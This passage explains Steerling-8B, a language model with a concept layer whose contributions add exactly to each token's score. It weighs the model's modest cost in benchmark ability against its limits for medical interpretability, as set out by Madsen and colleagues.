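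Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to create it. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model called Steerling-8B that has a layer of concepts just before the unembedding matrix. They built a library of over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. For every token y that the model might produce,

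score of y = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

Suppose the score for "insulin" is 6, with 4 from the concept "diabetes", 1 from "medication" and a remainder of 1. If a user removes "diabetes" at this layer, the score falls by exactly 4. These contributions add up to the score by construction, whereas an SAE's features only approximate an activation. The model also learned to fill in masked tokens, so a user can mask a word in the prompt to measure its effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

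The concept layer appears to reduce the model's ability moderately. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller training runs, the loss in ability did not grow with model size, and interpretability improved by the researchers' own measures. This is good evidence that making larger models interpretable need not reduce their ability more, at least up to this size.

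However, the exact sum explains only the last step. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters, and the rest of the network determines how active "diabetes" is. Finding out how would take the same methods as in any other model. The labels can also be wrong. For example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, so a reader would misunderstand its contribution to the score even though the number is exact. Madsen and colleagues, who give this example, state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model.

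Steerling-8B therefore offers less than Rudin asked for. A doctor can read three rules before using them on anyone, but can inspect the concepts behind an answer only after the model has produced it. An exact list of concepts doesn't show that the answer is medically right. The model can retrieve the training texts that most resemble its output, which might show whether a recommendation looks like a clinical guideline or an advertisement. Madsen and colleagues stress that this retrieval measures similarity, so the retrieved texts may not be the reason for the answer.
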